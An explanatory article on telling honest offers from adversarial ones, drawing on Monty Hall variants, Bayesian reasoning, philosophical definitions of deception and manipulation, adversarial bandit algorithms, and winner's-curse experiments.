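# Detecting adversarial intent: how to tell an honest offer from a scam

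## Chance, honest partners and opponents

Detecting adversarial intent means working out, from an offer or a piece of evidence, whether the party behind it is trying to exploit the way one reasons. The problem arises in trade, fraud, games and wherever else one side knows more than the other. Probability theory addresses part of it by describing how a reasoner should revise beliefs given new evidence, and philosophers have addressed another part by trying to define deception and manipulation. The problem is hard because an honest offer and a trap can look identical at the moment of decision. A well-known game-show puzzle illustrates this with simple fractions.

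### One offer, three hosts

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of the American television show *Let's Make a Deal*. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2. Whether she should accept depends on how the host came to open that door and make that offer.

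Suppose first that the host must always open a door the player did not pick, show a goat, and offer the switch. If she has picked the car, he chooses between the two goat doors at random. Now suppose she picks door 1 in 300 games, and the car is behind each door in 100 of them. When the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 about 50 times. When it is behind door 2, he must open door 3 all 100 times. When it is behind door 3, he must open door 2. A player who sees a goat behind door 3 is therefore in one of 150 games, and switching wins 100 of them, or 2/3.

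In Rosenthal's (2008) *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, the host instead slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens one of the other two doors. In 300 games, with the car behind each door in 100, he opens door 3 in about 150. In 50 of those he reveals the car, so they are excluded because the player didn't see it. Switching wins 50 of the remaining 100 games, or 1/2.

The third host offers the switch only to players who have picked the car. Enßlin and Westerkamp (2018), in *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem*, call him evil. If a player picks a goat, the host opens her door at once and the game ends. Switching therefore never wins. A player who always stays wins the car in 1/3 of all games.

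Hall himself could play this way. In July 1991, readers of *Parade* were still arguing over columnist Marilyn vos Savant's advice to switch. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported a test of that advice in Hall's dining room, using cardboard doors. Under the textbook rules, ten rounds of staying won four cars and ten rounds of switching won eight. This is close to the theoretical prediction, though ten rounds are too few to settle anything. Hall then reread the column, saw a loophole, and began to end the round whenever the contestant picked a goat. "Where does it say I have to let you switch every time?" he asked. The contestant kept switching whenever Hall let him, and lost all ten of the new rounds.

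According to Tierney, the rules of the real show let Hall choose whether to offer a switch, and he usually did not. Hall advised switching if the host has to open a door and make the offer every time, "but if he has the choice whether to allow a switch or not, beware." The mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who had analysed an earlier form of the puzzle in 1959, suggested to Tierney that the host could fix this by promising beforehand to open a door and then offer a switch.

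### Priors, likelihood ratios and the naive reasoner

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, brings the three calculations into one form. It needs two ingredients. The *prior* is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand, which in this game is 1/3 for each door. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the odds form, which Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, applies to the game, the rule reads:

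posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence, which here is that the host opened door 3, showed a goat and offered the switch. Doors 1 and 2 start out equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

| Host | Chance of this evidence if the car is behind door 2 | Chance of it if the car is behind door 1 | Likelihood ratio, door 2 to door 1 | Chance that switching wins |
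|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must show a goat and offer the switch | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opens a door by accident | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Offers only to players who picked the car | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The column for door 1 is the same in every row. The rows differ only in what the host would have done if the car had been behind door 2, and looking at the open door doesn't reveal that.

Priors matter too, as a Monty Hall variant in Fallis and Lewis's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* shows. The host follows the textbook rules, but the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. The player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The likelihood ratio still favours door 2 by 2 to 1, but door 1 was initially two and a half times as likely as door 2. The posterior odds are therefore 5 to 4 in favour of door 1, and the player should stay.

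Most people new to the puzzle say that the two closed doors are equally likely. Fallis and Lewis trace this answer to a sensible-sounding procedure in which people list the hypotheses with their priors, strike out those that the evidence contradicts, and scale up the remaining priors until they add to 1. The procedure yields 1/2 for all three hosts, which is right for the accidental host because chance selected the door. Someone who reasons this way is a *naive reasoner*, one who treats offers and evidence as if chance had produced them, even when someone chose them. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis before scaling up corrects the error.

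However, a player who has memorised the textbook answer, "always switch", does worse against the third host than one who has never heard of the problem and keeps her door. Rosenthal similarly criticises the popular explanation that the first door keeps its 1/3 chance because the host was always going to open another. He calls it "shaky" because it gives the right answer for the textbook game but fails under slight changes in the host's behaviour.

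In practice a player rarely knows which host she faces. Enßlin and Westerkamp therefore let the host play evil with probability *p*, offering the switch only when she has picked the car, and follow the textbook rules otherwise. Once he has shown a goat and offered the switch, the chance that the car is behind the player's own door is 1/(3 − 2*p*). If he plays evil half the time, this chance is 1/2, and switching gains nothing. The offer is still evidence that he is playing fair, because a fair host always makes it and an evil one makes it in only a third of games. It lowers the player's probability that he is evil from 1/2 to 1/4. But switching wins 2/3 of the time against a fair host and never against an evil one, so her overall chance of winning by switching is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the remaining 1/4 chance of bad intent is enough to cancel the advantage of switching.

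### What makes a party an opponent

An *indifferent environment* is a situation whose outcomes may depend on what an agent does but not on how the agent decides. Dice and weather are the usual examples. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home gets wet in the rain whether she studied the forecasts for an hour or decided on a whim. The host in the textbook Monty Hall problem also belongs in this class, although he is a person, knows where the car is and responds to the player's first pick. Alvarado observes that the rules constrain the host so tightly that a machine could replace him, so his motives do not matter. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, nobody can answer vos Savant's question without knowing the host's motivation. The two remarks are compatible because Alvarado is discussing a host with no discretion, while Diaconis is discussing one whose discretion vos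 Savant's column had not ruled out.

An *adversary*, or opponent, is a party that gains from the agent's loss and adapts to the agent's *policy*. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, such as "always switch".

Enßlin and Westerkamp give the clear example of a host who can read the player's mind. If she plans to stay, he always shows her a goat and offers the switch, which carries no risk for him because she will refuse. If she plans to switch, he makes the offer only when she has picked the car. He may therefore treat two players differently even when they pick the same door and the car is in the same place. An observer could test for this by varying the player's policy. Players who plan to stay win 1/3 of their games, and those who plan to switch win none. If three quarters of players plan to stay, this host opens another door in five games out of six, so he looks generous.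 Viewers who keep a tally will notice that the stayers would have won two thirds of their games by switching, and some of those viewers will come on the show planning to switch.

The merely evil host is a less clear-cut example of an opponent, since he follows one fixed habit with everybody. He counts as an opponent to the extent that he adopted the habit because he expects people to switch. Against either host, a player who stays keeps the 1/3 chance of winning they had at the start. Enßlin and Westerkamp suggest that this may be why so many people refuse to switch, though they offer the conjecture partly as entertainment and ran no experiment of their own.

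### Bargainers, liars and people who say only true things

Outside the game show there are more kinds of counterpart than these, and someone buying a used car can meet most of them. The indifferent environment includes the hail that dents the car on the way home. The honest partner is a friend who comes along, wants her to get a good car and tells her what he believes about it. The hard bargainer is a seller who wants the highest price he can get and will not go below £4,000, but answers every question truthfully. The liar is a seller who says the car has never been in an accident, though he believes it has. The manipulator is a seller who says nothing false but truthfully mentions that another man is coming to see the car at five o'clock, leaving out that the man is his brother-in-law and doesn't want to buy it.

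The hard bargainer fits the definition of an opponent over the price, because each pound he gains is a pound she loses and he will adjust to how she haggles. But both may want the sale to happen. His position is less clear if he says that £4,000 is the lowest he can go when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a negotiator who makes a similar claim, "That is the highest I can go." The philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that lying is asserting what one does not believe, even without intending to deceive. But one can argue that a negotiator does not intend to communicate anything he believes false if his counterpart knows the bargaining convention.

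The traditional definition of lying is narrower than Sorensen's. To lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied under the traditional definition, but he deceived nobody about where the comrade was.

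*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Unlike a lie, it has to succeed, and it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. A *palter* is a true statement made to suggest a falsehood. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before.

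Philosophers disagree about the edges of this definition:

- Some hold that a person can deceive by mistake, while many others reserve the word for intentional acts and call the rest misleading.
- Some think that the deceiver must believe the claim to be false. Others would include a man who convinces someone that a bridge is safe, when it is not, without having any belief about the bridge himself.
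- Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to keep a person from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding part of a newspaper. The objection is that ignorance is a different state from error, and that a person kept in the dark has acquired no false belief.

The dispute over hidden information matters most in practice, because a party who shows only the favourable evidence often causes both ignorance and false belief. The buyer does not know about the brother-in-law, so she believes in a rival who does not exist.

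### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some writers combine these accounts, and some doubt that any definition is possible.

In an influential version of the first approach, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This view fits misdirection better than nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target almost always notices. Radim Belohrad replies that manipulative influence may be open as long as the intent behind it is hidden.

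*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential account of manipulation. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator himself regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. But *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that trickery and pressure each explain only some of the clear cases.

The broad reading is safer for a person trying to protect herself, because she loses the money whether she is pressured or tricked. On that reading, manipulation is steering someone's choice by exploiting how they reason or feel, with or without a false statement. Hall demonstrated this on Tierney's contestant. After showing a goat, he offered the contestant $3,000 not to switch, then raised the offer in stages to $5,000. The contestant took the rising offers as a sign that the car was behind the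 other door, switched, and got a goat. Hall, who had never claimed that the car was there, explained afterwards that he had wanted the contestant to draw this inference.

A less clear case is a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if they heard of a 10% fatality rate. The statement is true, and the surgeon may sincerely want what is best for the patient. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The comparison shows that a choice of framing is not justified just because some framing is unavoidable. It does not settle whether the surgeon's wording is manipulative, and philosophers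 have reached no consensus on that.

### Opposed interests, deceptive intent and harm

The surgeon's case also suggests that opposed interests, deceptive intent and harm should be treated separately, since each can occur without the other two. If the buyer would have paid £4,500 for the car and the truthful seller would have taken £3,500, their interests in the price are opposed, but a sale at £4,000 deceives nobody and leaves both better off than no sale. A husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good on her, while thinking it ugly, intends to deceive her, but ordinarily he has no interest opposed to hers and does her no harm. And if a colleague wrongly tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, her mistake may cause him to miss a talk he wanted to hear, even though she believed what she said and wished him well.

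A loss is therefore weak evidence of bad intent if honest error or bad luck would have been just as likely to cause it. Likewise, a true statement is weak evidence of good intent if a manipulator would also have made it. A scam combines all three features, but the buyer knows only one from the start, that the seller wants her money. His intentions are hidden, and the harm may not show until after she has paid.

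## Telling an opponent from an indifferent environment by watching it

A buyer who deals with the same seller every week can learn more about him than one who meets him once, because she can change how she behaves and see whether he changes too. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) uses this idea to classify environments by how they react to an agent's private policy. An indifferent environment does not react, a friendly one reacts in ways that raise the agent's payoff, and an adversarial one reacts in ways that lower it. Others can see the agent's actions but not its policy, so an environment can react to the policy only by learning from past encounters or by spying.

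This definition is looser than the one used so far because it does not require an adversary to gain from the agent's loss. Ortega and Legg point out that "adversary" has a clear meaning in game theory only when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Most dealings are not like that, and an observer can often see how the other party reacts without knowing what it gains.

### Attitude as a number

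In their model the agent chooses an action *x* and the environment chooses a move *z*, each at random from a probability distribution. Each side has a default distribution, *Q*, which it uses if it learns nothing about the other, and may depart from it to some other distribution, *P*. Both choices enter one objective function:

*J* = expected payoff to the agent − (1/α) × *D*(agent) − (1/β) × *D*(environment)

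Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *P* and *Q*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical. The agent tries to make *J* large.

The sign of β shows whether the environment helps or opposes the agent. If β is positive, the environment maximizes *J*, as the agent does, and the last term lowers *J* when the environment leaves its default. If β is negative, the environment minimizes *J*, and the last term raises *J* instead, so the term still penalizes leaving the default.

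The size of β determines how strongly the environment reacts to the agent. When β is near zero, departures from the environment's default are penalized so heavily that it keeps to that default whatever the agent does. The penalty shrinks as β moves away from zero. The parameter α works the same way for the agent, and setting it to zero holds the agent to a policy chosen in advance, which lets us study the environment's reaction alone.

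For a given agent policy, the environment's best response is

*P*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*) × e^(β*U*(*z*)) / *N*

where *U*(*z*) is the payoff the agent can expect if the environment makes move *z*, and *N* scales the probabilities so that they add to 1.

### Four slot machines

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers, called arms. In each round the machine hides one reward behind one of the arms, and the player gets it if she pulls that arm. By default the reward goes behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. Four machines share this default and differ only in β.

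Suppose the player flips a fair coin in every round. Wherever the reward is, she has a 1/2 chance of finding it, so *U* is 1/2 for both placements. The exponential factor is then the same for both and cancels out. All four machines keep to their default, and the player earns 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.50 per round.

Suppose she pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500 rounds. In the first half, *U* is 1 if the reward is behind arm 1 and 0 if it is behind arm 2, so the probability that she finds it is 0.4e^β / (0.4e^β + 0.6). For the friendly machine, with β = 1, this is 1.087/1.687, or 0.64. In the second half, the probability is 0.6e^β / (0.6e^β + 0.4), which is 1.631/2.031, or 0.80, for the same machine. Her average is 0.72. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

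| Machine | β | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Half the rounds each, predictably | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The predictable player and the coin-flipper pull each arm equally often, so a machine unaffected by the player's policy would reward them at the same rate. The reward is always behind one arm or the other, so for an indifferent machine the success rates in the two single-arm columns must also add to 1. They add to 1.44 for the friendly machine and to about 0.55 and 0.25 for the adversarial ones.

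Flipping a coin is an example of *minimax* play, which means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. It guarantees 0.50 on average, even against a machine with full access to the policy, because there is no pattern to exploit. But against the indifferent machine the coin-flipper gives up 0.10 per round compared with always pulling arm 2, and against the friendly machine she gives up 0.30, so it is useful to know which machine she faces.

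Friendliness can also change which option is best. Ortega and Legg tested a four-armed machine in which the arm with the highest average payoff also had the least variable payoff. The best policy was mostly to pull that arm when β was near zero, and to mix several arms when β was negative. As β rose above zero, the best policy was again to stick to one arm, but the choice moved towards arms with more variable payoffs, because a friendly environment can shift a widely spread distribution more easily.

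### Testing for a reaction

Ortega and Legg propose testing whether an environment is reactive by checking if the agent's policy still helps to predict the environment's move once the agent's action is known. They express this as the mutual information between policy and move, given the action. It is zero if the environment is not reactive, and a positive value means that the environment has information about the policy.

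If the player chooses arms by coin flip for 1,000 rounds, she pulls arm 1 in about 500 of them, and the reward is behind arm 1 in about 200 of those rounds. If she then pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds in a row, an indifferent machine puts the reward there about 200 times again, but the machine with β = −1 does so only about 100 times. She pulled arm 1 in both sets of 500 rounds, so if nothing else changed, only her change of policy can explain the drop from 200 to 100.

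To tell the machines apart, the player also needs many rounds, and the machine must keep the same default and attitude throughout. She has to vary her own policy too, because a player who always flips coins will see the same 40–60 split from all four machines. Always flipping coins protects her best, but it prevents her from learning whether she needs that protection. Learning this costs her money, because each round she plays predictably against the machine with β = −1 earns her about 0.22 less than flipping a coin would.

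Weak hostility takes longer to detect. With β = −0.1, the formula gives the predictable player about 0.476 per round. That is 0.024 below 0.50, but chance alone typically moves an average over 1,000 rounds by about 0.016, so she would need several thousand rounds to be confident that the shortfall isn't chance.

A Bayesian version of the test puts a prior on β and updates it after each round. Suppose the player always pulls arm 1, and the only candidates are the indifferent machine and the one with β = −1. Each reward behind arm 2 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, in favour of the adversary, and each reward behind arm 1 gives a ratio of about 0.5. If the machine is adversarial, the evidence takes about 50 rounds on average to reach 100 to 1. This is a favourable case, because the player already knows the default and how strong the hostility would be.

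The test also misses traps that work the same way whatever the player plans to do, because it detects reaction rather than harm. It would classify the evil Monty Hall host, who offers a switch only to players who have picked the car, as indifferent, because he does so whether they plan to stay or to switch. It would catch the mind-reading host, who responds to those plans.

### Friend and foe in a gridworld

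A year earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had turned the problem into an exercise for learning programs. A gridworld is a small board of squares on which a program moves one step at a time. In the friend-or-foe environment, the program starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the white room, the reward's position is random. In the green room, a "friend" predicts the program's next choice from its past choices, giving more weight to recent ones, and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a "foe" predicts the same way but puts the reward in the box the program is least likely to choose.

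In the white room, the program only needs to learn which box holds the reward more often. In the green room, it should pick either box and stick to it, so that the friend can predict its choice. In the red room, it should choose at random.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning programs, Rainbow and A2C, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Both did well in the green room. In the red room, Rainbow learned to walk upwards into a wall and wait for one of its occasional random exploratory moves to carry it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first, but it did poorly once the training schedule had gradually cut the share of random moves to 1%. A2C learned to randomise its own moves and came close to the best achievable score in all three rooms.

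A2C's success is weak evidence that a program can recognise hostility, because the researchers trained it in each room separately and neither program had any memory of earlier rounds. The experiment showed that trial and error can find a suitable policy for a foe when the program trains only against that foe, but it did not test whether a program can work out which room it is in.

### Starting with trust and checking for a break

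Other researchers have looked for a single algorithm that does well whether or not the payoffs are random. They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between what the best single arm would have earned over all rounds and what the player earned. Over *n* rounds, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log *n* if each arm's payoffs come from fixed odds, but the best guarantee is of the order of √*n* if an adversary may choose the payoffs. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 14 versus 1,000.

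The algorithms that achieve these rates are different. UCB1, which plays the arm with the highest plausible average, achieves log *n* with fixed odds. But it is predictable, and an adversary can make its regret grow in proportion to *n*. Exp3 randomises and achieves √*n* against an adversary, but in its original form it pays about the same price when there is no adversary. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could have both advantages, and answered with a method that trusts first and checks continually. Their simplified version for two arms has three phases:

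1. Pull the arms at random with equal probability until one looks clearly better.
2. Play the better arm, but return to the other with a small and shrinking probability. If the first phase lasted 1,000 rounds, this probability is 5% at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round 100,000.
3. If the results stop looking random, switch for good to a version of Exp3.

The algorithm uses two kinds of check to decide whether to switch. The first tests whether the better arm is still ahead by about as much as it was at the end of the first phase, since a lead that grows too large is as suspicious as one that disappears. The second compares two estimates of each arm's average payoff. The plain estimate averages the payoffs the algorithm saw. The reweighted estimate weights each of those payoffs by the inverse of the probability of seeing it, so that rarely sampled periods are not underrepresented. Similarly,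 someone who visited a shop every day in January and once a month afterwards could count each later visit about thirty times to estimate its average price. If prices never changed, the plain and reweighted averages should roughly agree.

Bubeck and Slivkins describe the difficulty as a trade-off between attack and defence. The checks must be strict enough to stop an adversary from doing much damage before the switch, yet lenient enough that random payoffs rarely fail them, even though the algorithm hardly samples the weaker arm. They proved that checks can meet both requirements, though with some extra logarithmic factors in their bounds, and called the result a proof of concept.

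However, the alarm does not identify an opponent. In this literature, "adversarial" describes any sequence of payoffs that fixed odds did not generate, so a change of season can set off the switch as easily as a cheat can. Which of them caused it hardly matters for an algorithm designed only to limit its regret, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

### The price of looking rarely

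*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) showed that whether the extra factors can be removed depends on how regret is measured. Its algorithm achieves log *n* regret with fixed odds and roughly √*n* *pseudo-regret* against an adversary. Pseudo-regret compares the player with the arm that does best on average over all the ways chance might have turned out. Expected regret is stricter because it compares her with the best arm in each run. Auer and Chiang proved that no algorithm with log *n* regret under fixed odds can also keep expected regret near √*n* against an adversary who adapts to the algorithm's past choices.

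The proof describes an opponent who exploits the player's neglect of one arm. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise nothing. A player with very low regret can't pull arm 2 often. If we divide the game into phases, each three times as long as the last, there must be a phase in which she hardly pulls it. At the start of that phase the opponent raises arm 2's probability to 5/8. With a small but not negligible chance she misses the change, and then she loses 1/8 per round, compared with arm 2, for a very long time. If she starts pulling arm 2 more often, the opponent puts the probability back to 3/8, so she gains almost nothing from noticing the change.

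Looking at an arm only rarely also makes each check unreliable. Auer and Chiang's algorithm therefore uses weak tests, each with a constant rate of false alarms and of misses, and switches only after a number of positive results that grows with log *n*. This cuts the chance of mistaking a random arm for a rigged one to about 1/*n*. But the algorithm also takes longer to respond when an arm really is rigged, and their analysis includes the losses during this delay.

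### Defence without detection

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, dispensed with the tests. Their algorithm always randomises, and the probability of pulling an arm depends on the arm's estimated total loss so far, *L*:

probability = 1 / (η²(*L* − λ)²)

Here η is a step size that shrinks roughly as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add to 1. With fixed odds, an arm that is worse by Δ per round trails by about Δ*t* after *t* rounds, so its probability falls to about 1/(Δ²*t*). For a gap of 0.2, that is about one pull in 400 by round 10,000. Each such pull loses Δ on average, so the total loss over *n* rounds is about (log *n*)/Δ, the rate that suits a random environment. If that arm starts to do better, its estimated deficit shrinks and its probability rises again, so the algorithm doesn't first have to decide that the environment has become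 adversarial.

Zimmert and Seldin proved that this is optimal up to constant factors in both settings. Their result concerns pseudo-regret, so it does not conflict with Auer and Chiang's impossibility proof. They also built an environment in which the gap between the arms stays constant while the general level of payoffs moves. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both had regret close to proportional to *n* there, which is almost as bad as possible. Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method that chooses each arm with the probability that that arm is the best, given the evidence so far. Its usual form assumes that the odds never change, which makes it a naive reasoner in the sense used earlier.

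That assumption is at fault, not Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) develops forms of Thompson sampling whose prior describes how a strong adversary would play instead of describing chance outcomes. These are for an easier setting, in which the learner sees the reward every option would have given.

Much of the recent work avoids tests. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) divides methods into those that detect and switch and those that do neither, and observes that the latter usually adapt better to mixed cases, such as random data that someone has partly corrupted. Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...*, refined Tsallis-INF so that its guarantee against an adversary depends on how much the best arm loses rather than on the number of rounds. With ten arms and a million rounds, the older guarantee is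 on the order of 3,200. If the best arm loses only 1,000 in total, the new one is on the order of 100. An adversary who leaves one arm almost untouched can therefore do much less damage than in the worst case.

The problem is harder for someone who must test several options and then commit to one, like a firm that tries out suppliers before signing a long contract. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, prove that no method can be optimal for this task in both random and adversarial settings. The result dates from 2018, and they have since added computer-checked proofs. Against the worst adversary, a tester can hardly improve on sampling all the options uniformly at random, but if the payoffs are random, this wastes trials on obviously bad options. Any method that also guards against an adversary must therefore sometimes do worse when payoffs are random.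 In one family of cases, the task becomes harder by a factor of √(*K*/2) for *K* options, or tenfold for 200.

Their compromise ranks the options after every trial and samples the current second-best half as often as the best, the third-best a third as often, and so on. With four options, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Every option keeps a reasonable chance of being inspected, so an adversary cannot hide a change in one the tester has stopped checking.

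### Opponents who exploit the learning rule

Low regret protects a player less than it sounds, because regret compares the player with someone who pulled a single arm throughout against the same sequence of payoffs, and an opponent who reacts would have produced a different sequence. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) discusses adversaries whose payoffs depend on the player's last few moves. When the comparison accounts for those reactions, the best general upper bound on regret rises from the order of *n*^(1/2) to *n*^(2/3), or from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 over a million rounds.

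An opponent can also profit from knowing how the player learns. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed that an opponent facing common learning algorithms that follow running averages can sometimes earn strictly more than it could by committing openly to one policy and letting the learner respond as well as it can. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) works through an example in which the opponent changes how it plays halfway through the game. The learner carries its totals from the first half into the second, where they still affect its choices.

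A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, closes this loophole in the basic two-player game. It requires that the learner could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. But the protection has limits:

- *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) considers a learner with private information, whereas earlier work assumed that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. In this setting the opponent can eventually extract the whole surplus from any learner that relies on a no-regret algorithm, including those that meet the stricter standard.
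- *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that two learners who each meet it can still be manipulated together. In its example both learners want to match the opponent's action, while the opponent wants them to disagree. If he keeps both of them undecided between two actions, they disagree in half of all rounds.

A learner is sometimes better off using an algorithm that the other player can manipulate. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points to games in which both sides gain when it does, much as the player in the green room gains by being predictable.

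### One offer, or a patient opponent

All of these methods need repeated rounds, which a one-off offer does not provide. In the slot-machine example, a single disappointing pull of arm 1 multiplies the odds of an adversary by about 1.3, which raises a 50% probability to 57%. The test for a reaction also requires responding to the same offer with a different policy, and someone who gets the offer only once cannot do that.

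Watching more rounds does not help detect an opponent who can wait. As long as he behaves exactly as chance would, every round is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1. A thousand clean rounds are good evidence that there is no opponent who would have cheated by now, but no evidence that there isn't one who plans to start in round 1,001. The bandit guarantees still limit the damage, but they assume a cap on the loss in any single round. A seller who influences the size of the order can break that assumption by delivering ninety-nine orders of £10 and then disappearing with the £10,000 paid for the hundredth.

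## Why being made an offer is itself evidence

Someone who receives a single offer cannot test the other party by changing her policy, but she can ask why the offer reached her. Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* asks readers to imagine that they have just bought a rug for far less than they expected to pay. Most negotiators who picture this feel uneasy, because the seller's willingness to sell suggests that the rug is not as good as they thought. The reasoning behind their unease has three steps:

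1. The other party knows something about the deal's value that the buyer does not.
2. It proposes or accepts only deals from which it expects to gain.
3. The deals open to her are therefore not a random sample, and on average they are worse for her than the full range of deals would be.

Economists call this effect *adverse selection*. It can occur even if no one lies or wishes the buyer harm. It also does not matter who names the price, as long as the informed party can refuse.

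By Bayes' rule, the seller's agreement is evidence that the rug is bad to the extent that he would agree more readily if it were. If he would take £200 for a worn rug but never for a fine one, his agreement rules out a fine one. If he knows no more about rugs than the buyer does, or has to clear the shop by Friday, he would agree either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from his agreement.

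### Acquiring a company

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied how people handle this kind of inference. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reprints the problem they gave their subjects. A bidder wants to buy a company whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present owner the company is worth *V* dollars a share, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. It is worth 1.5*V* to the bidder, who would manage it better. She must bid before the project's result is known. The owner will know the result when he answers, and he will accept any bid of at least *V*.

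The owner accepts a bid of $60 only if *V* is 60 or less. In those cases *V* averages 30, so the company is worth $45 on average to the bidder, and she loses an average of $15. Most people expect a $60 bid to leave both sides with a profit, because they reason that the company is worth $50 on average to the owner and $75 to the bidder. If the owner accepts a bid of *B*, for any *B* up to $100, the company is worth *B*/2 on average to him and 3*B*/4 to her, so on average she loses a quarter of what she paid. Higher bids lose even more, so her best bid is zero.

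This result is strange because the company is always worth more to the bidder than to the owner, so a sale would always create value. But the owner accepts only when the company is worth no more to him than the bid, and the extra value to the bidder is too small to make up for that. If the company were worth three times as much to her as to the owner, an accepted bid of $60 would get her a company worth $90 to her on average. She would break even on average if it were worth exactly twice as much.

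### How people bid

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 unpaid participants and 66 who could win or lose money. Thaler reports that more than 90% of each group made a positive bid, and most bids were between $50 and $75. In a later experiment, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the company's true value after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

The problem is hard partly because the feedback is confusing. Over 100 rounds, someone who always bids $60 can expect no purchase about 40 times, a profit about 20 times and a loss about 40 times. A third of her purchases therefore look like good decisions.

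*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) removed the owner from the experiment. Subjects saw 100 face-down cards numbered 0 to 99, named a bid and turned over one card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the number. The best bid was still zero, yet average bids in the different versions ranged from 29 to 39. Subjects tended to lower their bids after a loss and raise them after a round in which they bought nothing, which helps explain why bids changed so little over time.

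Some subjects might have bid just because bidding zero is dull. So Charness and Levin ran a version with cards numbered 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and makes a small profit on average. More than 80% of bids were still too high.

Charness and Levin also tried a simpler version in which half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. A bid of 99 then wins 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability, for an average loss of 24.75. Only 30% to 59% of bids were zero, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. When they offered other people the same choice as a list of four lotteries, with the gains and losses written out, 39 of 46 chose the one equivalent to bidding zero. Most of the high bidders were therefore probably not taking a bad gamble knowingly. Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble working out what a future event, such as the success of their bid,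 would imply.

The cards are an indifferent environment, so the experiment also shows that a person can lose steadily to adverse selection without facing an opponent.

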